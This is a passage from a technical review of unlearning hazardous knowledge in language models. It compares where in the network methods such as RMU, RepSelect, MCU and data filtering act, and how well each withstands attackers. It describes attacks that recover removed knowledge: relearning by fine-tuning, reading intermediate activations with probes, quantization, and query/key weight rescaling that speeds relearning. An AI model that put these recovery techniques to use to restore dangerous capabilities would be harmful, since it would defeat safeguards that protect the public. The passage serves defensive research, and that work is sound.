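Dang and colleagues varied RMU's target layer in Zephyr-7B from layer 3 to layer 31 while keeping the target length c at 6.5. Unlearning worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed at layers 11 to 31. Activations grow longer with depth, and unlearning began to fail where their length exceeded c. In the early layers, activations on forget text started out shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the later layers, they started out longer, their length stayed the same, and the forget loss did not fall. The failure at later layers may therefore be due to the fixed c, so it is not clear evidence that hazardous knowledge passes through the first third of the network.

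A two-dimensional example shows how this could happen. Let u = (1, 0), so the target is (6.5, 0), and let the second coordinate hold the original information. Suppose an early layer's activation is (0, 2.5) and a late layer's is (0, 20). Suppose also that the three trained layers easily learn to add 6.5 along u but can't learn to cancel what earlier layers have written, because that differs from text to text. The early activation becomes (6.5, 2.5), which has a length of about 7 and points 69 degrees away from its original direction. The late activation becomes (6.5, 20), which is barely longer than before and has turned by only 18 degrees. Training can't remove its remaining squared error of 400, and the layers above would still receive mostly the original information.

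Adaptive RMU, which Dang and colleagues propose as a remedy, replaces the fixed length c with a multiple β of the original activation's length:

target = β|h₀(x_f)|u

With β = 5, the value they used for their main results, the target in the example is (12.5, 0) for the early activation and (100, 0) for the late one. If the trained layers again add the target without cancelling anything, the activations become (12.5, 2.5) and (100, 20). Both turn by 79 degrees, so the disruption is equally strong at the two depths.

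The table gives the accuracy of Zephyr-7B with the target at layer 7.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 28.8% | 28.8% | 56.8% |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7% | 26.5% | 55.0% |

Adaptive RMU removed slightly more knowledge at layer 7 but also reduced general ability slightly more. Similarly, when Dang and colleagues raised c in ordinary RMU, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell faster, but MMLU accuracy also fell substantially.

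The gain at other depths was larger. Dang and colleagues report that, compared with RMU, Adaptive RMU lowered biology accuracy by an average of 13.1% at layers 3 to 10 and 15.6% at layers 11 to 31. For cybersecurity, the figures were 3.6% and 9.6%. A scaling fault therefore explains part of the apparent depth effect, but probably not all of it. If RMU left biology accuracy near the original 64% in the later layers, a drop of 15.6 percentage points would bring the average only to about 48%, well above guessing. Unlearning may work much better than that average at some later layers, but a developer can't assume that Adaptive RMU works equally well at every layer.

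Dang and colleagues also measured how sensitive layers at different depths are to noise. They added a fixed vector ξ to the average activation on forget text and computed

|g(h + ξ) − g(h)|² / |g(h)|²

where g(h) is the output of the later layer under study. In Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, this ratio fell with depth, so a deeper layer needs a larger disturbance for the same relative effect. The finding supports scaling the target, but it may not be separate evidence about depth. If the noise shifts an output of length 2 by 1 unit, the ratio is 0.25, and if it shifts an output of length 10 by the same amount, the ratio is 0.01. Longer activations alone would therefore make deeper layers look less sensitive. Scaling the noise to the activation's length at each layer would show whether any difference remains.

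RMU remains a standard baseline, though newer methods can outperform it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a projection method. Compared with RMU, it left both Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B with lower accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions and slightly higher MMLU scores.

### How the measure changes the best depth

Researchers who compare depths often measure different things. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, studied gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, which trains the model to give the forget text a lower probability. It has no target layer, because the loss depends only on the text the model predicts, and training can change every layer. For each group of layers, they computed

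e = ∇R · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the unlearning loss and ∇R is the gradient of the model's prediction loss on some other text. A negative value means that a training step makes the model worse at predicting that text. The developer wants this on the forget set but not on the retain set.

In Llama-2-7B, the values were negative for both sets and much larger in magnitude in the first third of the layers than in the rest. Gradient ascent therefore had its strongest effect in the shallow layers, but much of that effect was damage. Wang and colleagues conclude that it distorts general knowledge encoded there and has milder side effects in the middle and deep layers.

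Whether this favours shallow layers depends on the developer's goal. If a shallow layer scores −10 on the forget set and −9 on the retain set, while a deeper layer scores −2 and −0.5, the shallow layer contributes five times as much forgetting, so a developer who wants the largest effect would train it. But the deeper layer achieves 4 units of forgetting for each unit of damage, compared with about 1.1 for the shallow one, so a developer who wants the fewest side effects would train the deeper layer.

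The pattern may also be specific to gradient ascent, which tends to overshoot. Its gradient for each token contains the factor 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. As p falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the factor grows from 2 to 1,000, so training pushes hardest on the tokens it has already suppressed. When Wang and colleagues added a weight to counteract this factor, the damage to other text became much smaller than the gain in forgetting. RMU's forget loss has no such factor, and at its usual setting RMU can't change any layer above 7.

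A sweep in a smaller model seems to favour late layers. Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used Adaptive RMU in a competition to remove stories, real documents and invented personal details from language models. They tried every group of three neighbouring layers in the 16-layer OLMo-1B and scored the results in three ways. The task score combines how poorly the model reproduces the forget set with how well it reproduces the retain set. The second score measures resistance to membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a text was in the training data:

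1 − 2|AUROC − 0.5|

The score is 1 when the attacker does no better than guessing. The third score is accuracy on MMLU. The table shows the first two scores for some of the groups.

| Trained layers | Task score | Resistance to membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.547 | 0.062 |
| 5–7 | 0.637 | 0.357 |
| 8–10 | 0.631 | 0.362 |
| 10–12 | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 12–14 | 0.565 | 0.835 |
| 13–15 | 0.538 | 0.747 |

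Layers 12–14 had the best average of the three scores, and Dosajh and Sanghi conclude that later layers are the better choice for facts such as phone numbers. That ranking comes almost entirely from the membership inference score. Moving from layers 5–7 to layers 12–14 raised resistance to membership inference by 0.478 but lowered the task score by 0.072. The attacker's AUROC went from 0.82 to 0.58 (or, equivalently, from 0.18 to 0.42). MMLU accuracy was close to chance at every depth, between 23% and 27%, so it can't show which layers best preserve general ability.

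Dosajh and Sanghi suggest that the difference from RMU's early layers comes from the kind of knowledge being removed, since questions about weapons need more understanding of context than a phone number does. A simpler explanation is that their task score was highest at layers 5 to 7 for the facts they wanted to remove. The sweep is also noisy, with a task score for layers 10 to 12 about half that of the groups one layer earlier and one layer later. They also recommend layers 24 to 26 for the 32-layer version of the model, but they tested only the smaller one.

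Whether someone can tell that a document was in the training data matters for privacy and copyright, but much less for hazardous knowledge, because the virology papers in the forget set are already published. A developer worried about weapons would care more about whether the model can still answer hazardous questions, and the middle layers did better on this sweep's closest measure of that.

### Where facts are looked up and where answers form

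The scores so far measure the model's output. An attacker who holds the weights can also read the activations at intermediate layers, where a fact may survive even though the model no longer states it. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, compared sites with this in mind, building on research that divides fact recall into two stages. First, MLP blocks look up information about the subject, such as an athlete's sport, and add it to the residual stream. Later components then extract the sport and turn it into the next word.

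Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup stage, they trained a probe at each layer to predict the correct sport, then chose the MLP blocks in the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. For comparison, they trained the same number of parameters in components chosen by causal tracing and similar methods, which select for a large effect on the final answer and tend to pick out the extraction stage.

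When Guo and colleagues turned the questions into multiple choice, only the models edited at the lookup stage gave the new sport at a meaningful rate, more than 40% above the other methods. Editing the parts of the model chosen by causal tracing often worked no better than training the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. The choice of localisation method made a large difference for edits to individual athletes, but most methods did about equally well when the task was to change the sport of every basketball player at once.

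Guo and colleagues then trained new probes on unedited athletes and used them to test which sport the model still associated with the edited ones. After edits chosen by causal tracing, probes in early layers still detected the original sport almost 100% of the time. After edits to the lookup stage, they detected it less often than with any other method, and the new sport appeared earlier in the network. Retraining on half of the edited athletes restored about 20% of the original knowledge about the other half after lookup-stage edits, compared with up to 63% after other methods.

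Part of the reason is that an edit leaves the layers below it unchanged. Suppose layer 6 retrieves "basketball" and layer 20 turns it into a word. After an edit at layer 20, the model can write "golf" while a probe at layer 10 still detects "basketball". An edit at layer 6 can stop the fact from entering the residual stream. Adaptive RMU, applied at layers 12 to 14, likewise leaves the layers below 12 unchanged.

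Editing methods have a practical weakness in that they can leave traces of the facts they edit. Guo and colleagues cite Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), who recovered the correct answers to edited facts from the intermediate residual stream and by rephrasing the prompt. They also cite Hong and colleagues (2024), who aimed their unlearning at the MLP blocks where such traces remain but found no practical way to remove them completely.

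The multiple-choice test gives the strongest evidence for targeting the lookup stage. The probe test partly favours that stage by design, since Guo and colleagues used the same kind of probe to choose the layers. The task was also unusually simple, with one fact per athlete and three possible sports. Guo and colleagues could not use probes on a second dataset of more varied facts, so they traced which MLP blocks fed the extraction components. The lookup edits again held up best under multiple choice and rephrasing. Knowledge of how to carry out a laboratory procedure may not have a single lookup stage that a developer could find with probes or tracing.

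Li and colleagues tested for hazardous knowledge by training probes at every layer of their CUT models to pick the right option on half of the WMDP questions in biology and cybersecurity. On the other half, the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They take this as evidence that CUT does more than hide the knowledge superficially. It is good evidence that an attacker can't read the answer directly from an intermediate layer. It is weaker evidence about what the weights contain, because the unchanged layers above the target may hold facts that the model no longer retrieves when its activations are disrupted.

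Some recent methods still choose their layers by causal tracing. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find a run of important MLP layers, then edits the output matrices there. The edit steers the output for a forgotten fact towards a neutral result, such as the token that ends a text. In the version for small forget sets, the new output must also be orthogonal to the original one.

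Lin and colleagues used a variant for larger sets to try to remove 1,000 facts from the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. On one dataset, the average probability of the original answer fell from 22.1% to zero, but it was still 5.1% when the questions were rephrased. Accuracy on related facts that the model should have kept fell from 20.6% to 12.4%. On a second dataset, the probability of the original answer fell only from 33.8% to 25.3%. They did not compare their chosen layers with others, so it is unclear whether the choice of layers explains why the removal was incomplete.

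### Choosing layers by forgetting and damage

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, choose layers by comparing the expected forgetting with the expected damage. Their method, FOM-UL, gives each layer the score

|∇L_forget| / (|∇L_retain| + ε)

which is the size of the gradient on the forget set divided by its size on the retain set, with a small ε to avoid division by zero. A layer with gradients of 8 and 8 scores about 1, and one with gradients of 3 and 1 scores about 3, so FOM-UL would train the second layer first. If the model still reproduces too much of the forget set afterwards, the method adds the layer with the next-highest score and trains again. Unlike Wang and colleagues' measure, the score ignores the angle between the two gradients. It can therefore reject a layer where both are large but at right angles, so that a small change for one purpose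 would barely affect the other.

Ranjan and colleagues varied which layers of the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B they trained and used the same loss each time. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 10 and measure overlap with reference text. Lower is better for memorisation, and higher is better for utility, which is measured on the retain set.

| Trained layers | Memorisation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.80 | 2.90 |
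| One late layer | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| Four middle-to-late layers | 1.42 | 2.91 |
| Four early layers | 4.80 | 2.05 |
| Twelve layers at all depths | 1.28 | 2.80 |
| Chosen by FOM-UL | 1.24 | 2.90 |

With FOM-UL, four early layers did far worse than four later ones on both measures. This doesn't necessarily conflict with RMU's success at layer 7, because RMU computes its loss from the activation at the target layer, which gives the layers just below it a direct training signal. FOM-UL computes its loss from the text the model produces, which an early layer can influence only through all the layers above it.

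Ranjan and colleagues tested rephrased questions and jailbreaks, and FOM-UL held up better than the other methods in the jailbreak test. But they did not probe the intermediate layers, where Guo and colleagues found the original facts after other edits. The result therefore supports disrupting middle-to-late layers against attackers who can only write prompts. It does not show what someone with the weights could still read from earlier layers.

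### Unlearning after quantization

People who download a model often quantize it, which means rounding its weights to a coarse grid so that it needs less memory. This can undo unlearning even when nobody is trying to. Suppose the grid has steps of 0.1 and a weight of 0.52 rounds to 0.5. If unlearning moves the weight to 0.54, it still rounds to 0.5 and the edit disappears. A larger change, to 0.56, would round to 0.6, so the edit would survive and grow from 0.04 to 0.1. Ranjan and colleagues argue that training only a few layers changes each trained weight more than training the whole model does, so more of the changes should survive.

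They tested this by rounding the weights of the unlearned Llama-3.2-1B models to 8 and 4 bits. The table compares FOM-UL with four other methods. Gradient ascent and NPO, which treats the forget set as examples of bad answers, train all the weights. SURE (used with NPO) and LUNAR train a small share of them.

| Method | Memorisation, full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit | Utility, full precision | 4-bit |
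|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 4.24 | 5.32 | 5.94 | 2.07 | 1.67 |
| NPO | 2.06 | 3.12 | 3.68 | 2.36 | 2.00 |
| SURE with NPO | 1.60 | 2.06 | 2.42 | 1.96 | 1.80 |
| LUNAR | 1.28 | 3.14 | 3.88 | 2.06 | 1.70 |
| FOM-UL | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.44 | 2.90 | 2.04 |

At 4 bits, gradient ascent had lost its whole effect, judged against the original model's memorisation score of 5.80. FOM-UL kept most of its effect, but its memorisation score roughly doubled, to the same level as SURE's. It still had better utility than SURE, but by a smaller margin. LUNAR was almost as good as FOM-UL at full precision but much worse at 4 bits, so training few weights isn't enough to protect unlearning from rounding.

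Ranjan and colleagues also measured the share of edited weights that had moved by at least half a grid step. It was 5.6% for FOM-UL, 2.8% for SURE, 2.1% for LUNAR and below 1% for the two methods that train everything. The order broadly fits their explanation, but this measure is only a rough guide to which edits survive rounding. With a grid step of 0.1, a weight that moves from 0.46 to 0.54 still rounds to 0.5 despite moving more than half a step, while one that moves only from 0.54 to 0.56 rounds to a new value. Comparing the rounded weights before and after unlearning would give the exact share of edits that survive.

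## Weight-level removal and resistance to fine-tuning

Someone who has downloaded an unlearned model can fine-tune it to bring back the removed knowledge. Unlike prompting or probing, this relearning attack can change every layer, including those the developer left alone. RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts activations at one early layer, changes only layers 5 to 7 of a 32-layer model. An attacker can train those layers to stop causing the disruption, or train layers 8 to 31 to work around it. The attacker doesn't need to know which layers the developer chose, because gradient descent adjusts whichever weights lower the loss fastest.

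Depth alone therefore gives little protection. Developers can instead choose more carefully which directions to change in each weight matrix, or try to keep the knowledge out of the weights from the start.

### How little training it took

It can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning has recovered old knowledge or taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024) separated the two by splitting the facts into sets T and V that share as little information as possible. The developer applies unlearning to both sets, the attacker fine-tunes on T alone, and the test measures accuracy on V. Since T doesn't contain the answers to V, an improvement on V suggests that the weights still held the knowledge. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88% for the best unlearning methods of the time.

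Other early results were similar. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of studies, including Łucki and colleagues (2024), in which at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning undid the safeguards.

Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) developed TAR, a method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make the attacks fail. But TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly when Qi and colleagues re-evaluated it and when Che and colleagues included it in their tests of model tampering. It also made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison for these reasons and because its training takes a lot of compute and is delicate.

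### Choosing directions within a weight matrix

A weight matrix with 4,096 inputs can respond to 4,096 independent directions in the activation it reads. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) argue in *RepSelect* that unlearning is easy to reverse because existing methods change the same directions that an attacker's fine-tuning restores. For a matrix in an MLP block, the gradient of the unlearning loss is a sum over tokens,

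G = Σ g_t a_tᵀ

where a_t is the activation entering the matrix at token t, and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Singular value decomposition splits G into pairs of input and output directions, each with a singular value that measures its strength.

In text about hazardous biology, the strongest activation directions correspond to common words and broad topics such as viruses and outbreaks. Much of the change that fine-tuning makes to a model is also along these directions. Within the directions that Sondej and colleagues analysed in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 strongest received 34% of the update from an attacker's fine-tuning. They received 33% to 41% of the updates from existing unlearning methods, but only about 6% of RepSelect's.

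RepSelect first trains a temporary adapter on the forget set, so that the model readily shows the behaviour the developer wants to remove. With the adapter active, it accumulates the gradient G in one pass over the forget set and finds the 512 strongest directions. It then multiplies the part of G along each direction i by λ_min/λ_i, where λ_i is that direction's singular value and λ_min is the smallest of the 512. It does this first on the input side and then on the output side. Finally, it discards the adapter and changes the weights in a single step along the filtered gradient.

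Suppose the original gradient has singular values of 10 and 1 along two directions. The input-side filter reduces the first from 10 to 1, and the output-side filter reduces it to 0.1, while the second stays at 1. Most of the edit therefore lies along the direction that was weaker in the original gradient. An attacker who fine-tunes on similar text would get a gradient with singular values close to 10 and 1. Only 1/(100 + 1), or about 1%, of that gradient's squared size lies along the second direction, so the attack barely changes most of the edit.

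In Sondej and colleagues' measurements, the strongest directions were more typical of the forget set than the weaker ones, which doesn't quite support their description of the weaker ones as specific to that set. The ten strongest directions held 19.3% of the activations' variance on the forget set and 4.5% on the retain set, a ratio of 4.3. For directions 300 to 400, the ratio was only 1.4. The strong directions do more damage because each also holds about 0.45% of the variance on the retain set, compared with 0.04% for each of the weaker ones.

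To compare methods fairly, Sondej and colleagues stopped unlearning once a model's predictions on Wikipedia text had shifted by a small fixed amount. The attacker then fine-tuned the model for ten epochs on related hazardous facts. On biology questions outside the attacker's data, the original Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct answer an average probability per token of at most 16.8%. The figure was 14.8% for NPO and 3.8% for RepSelect, up from 2.0% before the attack. Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect's reduction after fine-tuning was 4 to 40 times as large as the best reduction from five other methods, including RMU.

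RepSelect outperforms RMU mainly because it has smaller side effects. Within the limit on side effects, RMU had lowered the probability only from 16.0% to 15.9%, so relearning had almost nothing to restore. When the models wrote their own answers after relearning, the overlap with the correct answers was 28.3% for the original model, 27.9% for RMU and 16.9% for RepSelect. When the limit was raised thirtyfold, the probability fell to 0.5% with RepSelect and stayed above 11% with every other method. However, RepSelect's MMLU score fell from 71% to 49%, and the other methods kept settings chosen for the tighter limit.

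RepSelect was less effective against harmful tendencies than against knowledge. For answers about abusing animals, the probability of each token was only about 13% lower after relearning than it had been originally. Sondej and colleagues point out that this reduction compounds, so a 50-token answer keeps about 0.1% of its original probability (0.87⁵⁰). But that figure is for one exact wording, and the model could still give a harmful answer in other words.

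### Directions that relearning restores slowly

Xiao and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis by tracking activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. Unlearning mostly moved the activations along a few dominant directions, those with the most variance, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Changes along the minor directions lasted better. Their theory, which treats training as approximately linear, gives

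recovery along direction k ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ_k²T)

where σ_k² is the variance along direction k, T is the number of attack steps and c is a constant. Suppose cσ² is 0.1 for a dominant direction and 0.001 for a minor one. After 30 steps, relearning has reversed 95% of the change along the dominant direction but only 3% along the minor one. Reversing 95% of the change along the minor direction would take 3,000 steps.

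The formula predicts a delay but not permanent removal. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that some minor directions may never recover, because they encode details that vary from one example to the next. If so, fine-tuning on related facts would not consistently push those directions back towards their original values.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), changes the loss. Let P be an operation that removes the average activation's direction and the other dominant directions. RMU's forget loss then becomes

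|P(h) − cu|²

where cu is still RMU's random target (this c is the target's length, not the constant above). The loss no longer depends on the activation along the dominant directions, so training has no reason to change the activation there. Developers can combine MCU with CIR, an earlier method that filters the gradient in much the same way as RepSelect.

The table shows accuracy on held-out questions for Llama-3.1-8B. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology. MLP Breaking, another unlearning loss, pushes the outputs of MLP blocks away from their original directions.

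| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Relearned | Biology, unlearned | Relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

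Adding MCU to plain RMU lowered accuracy after relearning by only about one percentage point, which is too little to mean much with held-out sets of roughly 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions. MCU helped more on a set of historical dates, where accuracy after relearning fell from 64.3% to 54.9%. It also lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by 7 to 8 points when combined with RMU and CIR. Plain RMU had large side effects in these tests, lowering MMLU from 65.1% to 52.8% in the cybersecurity run and to 45.5% in the biology run. With CIR, MMLU stayed within two points of the original.

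In a control experiment, Xiao and colleagues used MLP Breaking with CIR on the cybersecurity questions and removed 32 directions from the loss. Accuracy after relearning was 31.6% with the dominant directions removed, 36.9% with directions from the middle of the ranking removed, and 37.6% with random directions removed, so the benefit depended on which directions they removed as well as how many. MCU also kept its advantage in comparisons between models that had forgotten the same amount before the attack.

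### Sharpness-aware and layered unlearning

Before each unlearning step, sharpness-aware training shifts the weights slightly towards relearning and computes the update at the shifted weights. This is meant to keep the knowledge removed throughout a small region around the model's weights, so that an attacker has to move them further to restore it.

Sharpness-aware training has given inconsistent results. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, adding it to MLP Breaking with CIR lowered cybersecurity accuracy after relearning from 37.2% to 28.5%, a better result than MCU's, but raised biology accuracy from 29.7% to 31.4%. Adding it to RMU with CIR lowered biology accuracy after relearning from 47.6% to 33.0%, but also lowered MMLU from 63.7% to 57.2%. When Sondej and colleagues combined sharpness-aware training with NPO, the answer probability after relearning was 15.6%, slightly worse than the 14.8%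 for NPO alone. They kept NPO's settings, so tuning the combination might have helped.

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suspected that ordinary unlearning creates one shared mechanism that suppresses all the removed knowledge, so that relearning any part of that knowledge switches the mechanism off. Their method instead divides the forget set into parts A, B and C and unlearns them in stages. The model first unlearns A while retaining B and C, then unlearns A and B while retaining C, and finally unlearns all three.

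The first stage has to suppress A without suppressing B or C, so it should create a mechanism specific to A. Relearning C doesn't require switching that mechanism off. The protection should therefore work mostly in one direction, and Qian and colleagues found this with RMU on Zephyr-7B. The table gives accuracy on hazardous questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Attacker trains on | Tested on | Training data | RMU | Layered RMU |
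|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | Multiple-choice questions | 43% | 26% |
| C | A | Raw text | 50% | 36% |
| A | C | Multiple-choice questions | 45% | 50% |
| A | C | Raw text | 49% | 54% |

Layering stopped an attacker who trained on questions about C from recovering A. An attacker who trained on A recovered slightly more of C than with ordinary RMU. Training on raw text was a stronger attack than training on questions, and it weakened the protection but didn't remove it. A developer would presumably put the most dangerous knowledge in A, but an attacker with some examples from A could still use them to recover the rest.

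Layering also needs careful tuning at every stage. The model has to learn to tell every pair of parts apart, and the number of pairs grows from 3 with three parts to 45 with ten, so Qian and colleagues don't expect the method to scale to many parts.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the weights

If a model never learns dangerous knowledge, the developer doesn't have to choose where in the model to suppress it, and an attacker has no suppressed knowledge to restore. O'Brien and colleagues studied this case by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. A weaker version used a classifier in the final training stage to keep flagged documents that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation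 used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

One study compared filtering with circuit breakers, used alone and combined with latent adversarial training. The circuit breakers and latent adversarial training acted at layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Under ordinary testing and prompt attacks, filtering and circuit breakers performed about equally well overall, though circuit breakers did better when the attacker put example questions and answers in the prompt. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning far better than the models with circuit breakers. In this attack, the attacker trained for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs.

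Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly made the circuit breakers ineffective, even though they were spread over six depths, but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions unchanged. Filtering did worse than circuit breakers against only one of the attacks that altered the model's weights or activations. That attack optimised changes to the activations while the model answered multiple-choice questions. It failed when the model had to score each answer without seeing the others, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the model general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

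Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on hazardous questions. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it worse at using such passages and more resistant to attacks on its activations. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can already find the right passage may gain little from the model.

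A developer who filters the data has to find the dangerous documents before training, and loses whatever else those documents would have taught the model. Gradient routing instead confines dangerous knowledge to a reserved set of weights that the developer can delete before release. If a flagged document produces a gradient of 0.2 for an ordinary weight and 0.3 for a reserved one, training sets the first gradient to 0 and keeps the second, so the document updates only the reserved weight. Anthropic's selective gradient masking uses the same principle.

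With this method, the developer chooses where the knowledge is stored and doesn't have to search for it afterwards. The developer could also keep a complete copy of the model for trusted users. The main risk is that training on documents the developer failed to flag stores the same facts in the ordinary weights. Deleting the reserved weights would then leave those facts in the model.

### Rescaling the weights

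Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that removing information is not enough to make a model resist fine-tuning. Their paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, shows that an attacker can change how fast a model learns without changing its behavior.

The method uses a symmetry in the attention block. To decide how much one token should attend to another, an attention head computes the score

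(W_Q x)·(W_K y)

where x and y are the two tokens' activations, and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. If the attacker multiplies W_Q by α and divides W_K by α, the two factors cancel. Every attention score stays the same, and so does every output. The change takes one pass over these matrices and requires no data or training.

It does change the gradients, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the size of the other. Suppose the score is just q × k, with q = k = 1, and the attacker wants to raise it. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step adds 0.01k to q and 0.01q to k:

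1.01 × 1.01 ≈ 1.02

With α = 8, the weights start at q = 8 and k = 0.125. Their product is still 1, but the same step gives

8.00125 × 0.205 ≈ 1.64

The score has risen about 32 times as much. In general, rescaling has the same effect as dividing W_Q's learning rate by α² and multiplying W_K's by α², where α² is 64 when α = 8.

Rosati and colleagues applied this to O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model and the one with the strong filter. They fine-tuned all the weights on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology for 293 updates, with three orderings of the training data. The table shows the average accuracies and the median number of updates before a model first reached 60% on the training questions.

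| Model | α | Updates to reach 60% | Final training accuracy | Final held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

With α = 8, the filtered model reached 69.3% on the training questions, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model with its original weights. Rescaling could also make the unfiltered model, which had seen all the dangerous documents, learn more slowly than the filtered one. The simple example can't explain that slowdown, since α = 1/24 would speed up learning there too. The steps for some weights may have become so large that they disrupted training in the full network.

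These results show that a model can relearn slowly under one standard attack and still contain the information. Rosati and colleagues also conclude that the resistance reported for filtering is simply an artefact of how the weights are scaled, but their evidence for this is weaker. On held-out questions, which test recovered knowledge better than the training questions do, rescaling only reduced the unfiltered model's lead from 14.7 to 6.0 percentage points. They also compared a filtered model rescaled to learn faster with an unfiltered model at its original scale. A fairer comparison would search for the fastest scaling of each model.

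The experiment was also small, covering one pair of models, three runs each and 100 held-out questions, and the attacker saw only 1,172 training examples. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 10,000 steps of raw text, so the new result doesn't show how rescaling would affect a long attack. Some of the improvement may also come from test-taking tricks, because Rosati and colleagues trained and tested on the full set of biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on that set, so they built stricter versions.

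The choice of optimiser matters too. Rosati and colleagues used plain gradient descent, whose steps grow with the gradient. Adam, a common alternative, takes steps of roughly constant size. In the example, adding 0.01 to each weight when α = 8 gives 8.01 × 0.135, or about 1.08. This change is only about four times as large as it would be without rescaling.

In general, the information in a released model can't by itself guarantee more than one step of resistance to fine-tuning. Suppose the correct answer Y always equals the input X, which is either 1 or −1, and the model outputs aX. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about Y. The squared-error loss is ½(a − 1)², so its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step with a learning rate of 1 therefore reaches a = 1, where the model's output is always correct.

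The order of training data can also change recovery time without changing the information in the weights. Suppose a one-weight model starts at 0 and learns a harmful label of 1 or −1 with a learning rate of 0.1, which moves the weight to 0.1 or −0.1. Twenty later examples with a label of 0 then shrink it to about 0.012 or −0.012. The label can still be read from the weight's sign, but the weight is now further from the label, so relearning takes longer. In a small language model, Rosati and colleagues likewise found that recovery tended to be faster when the target data came later in training.

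Rescaling can speed up relearning after unlearning as well as after filtering. Rosati and colleagues trained a very small model, BERT-Tiny, to forget how to distinguish two categories of news. Relearning took 280 steps without rescaling and 25 steps with α = 32. This was a single run on a simple task, but the two versions had identical outputs and internal representations before relearning, so a difference in stored information can't explain the gap.

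The same concern applies to RepSelect and MCU, because they depend on the attacker's gradients being weak in the directions that carry the edit, and rescaling might strengthen those gradients. One attack by Sondej and colleagues gives some evidence that RepSelect would resist rescaling. The attack removed the 512 strongest directions from the fine-tuning gradient and trained only on the rest, with steps up to ten times the usual size. This raised the answer probability from 2.0% to 2.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 3.8%. But the attack did not rescale the remaining directions relative to one another, so a well-chosen rescaling could still be faster.

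## Testing a placement against an attacker who knows it

Defences are usually tested first against attacks that already existed. Several have looked much weaker against attacks designed for them. For example, an optimiser recovered behaviour that a clamp had suppressed, and rescaling a filtered model's weights before fine-tuning made the model relearn faster. A developer therefore needs to test a placement with adaptive attacks, whose designers know how the defence works and where it acts.

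### A test procedure

Testers first state what the attacker can see and change. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish attackers who see only the model's text, those who also see the scores it gives to possible outputs, and those who have the weights, activations and gradients. They allow all three kinds plenty of computing power, because they don't regard a defence as secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can beat it in a day. Stating the attacker's access stops a developer from presenting a result about users of a hosted chatbot as if it applied to people who have downloaded the model.

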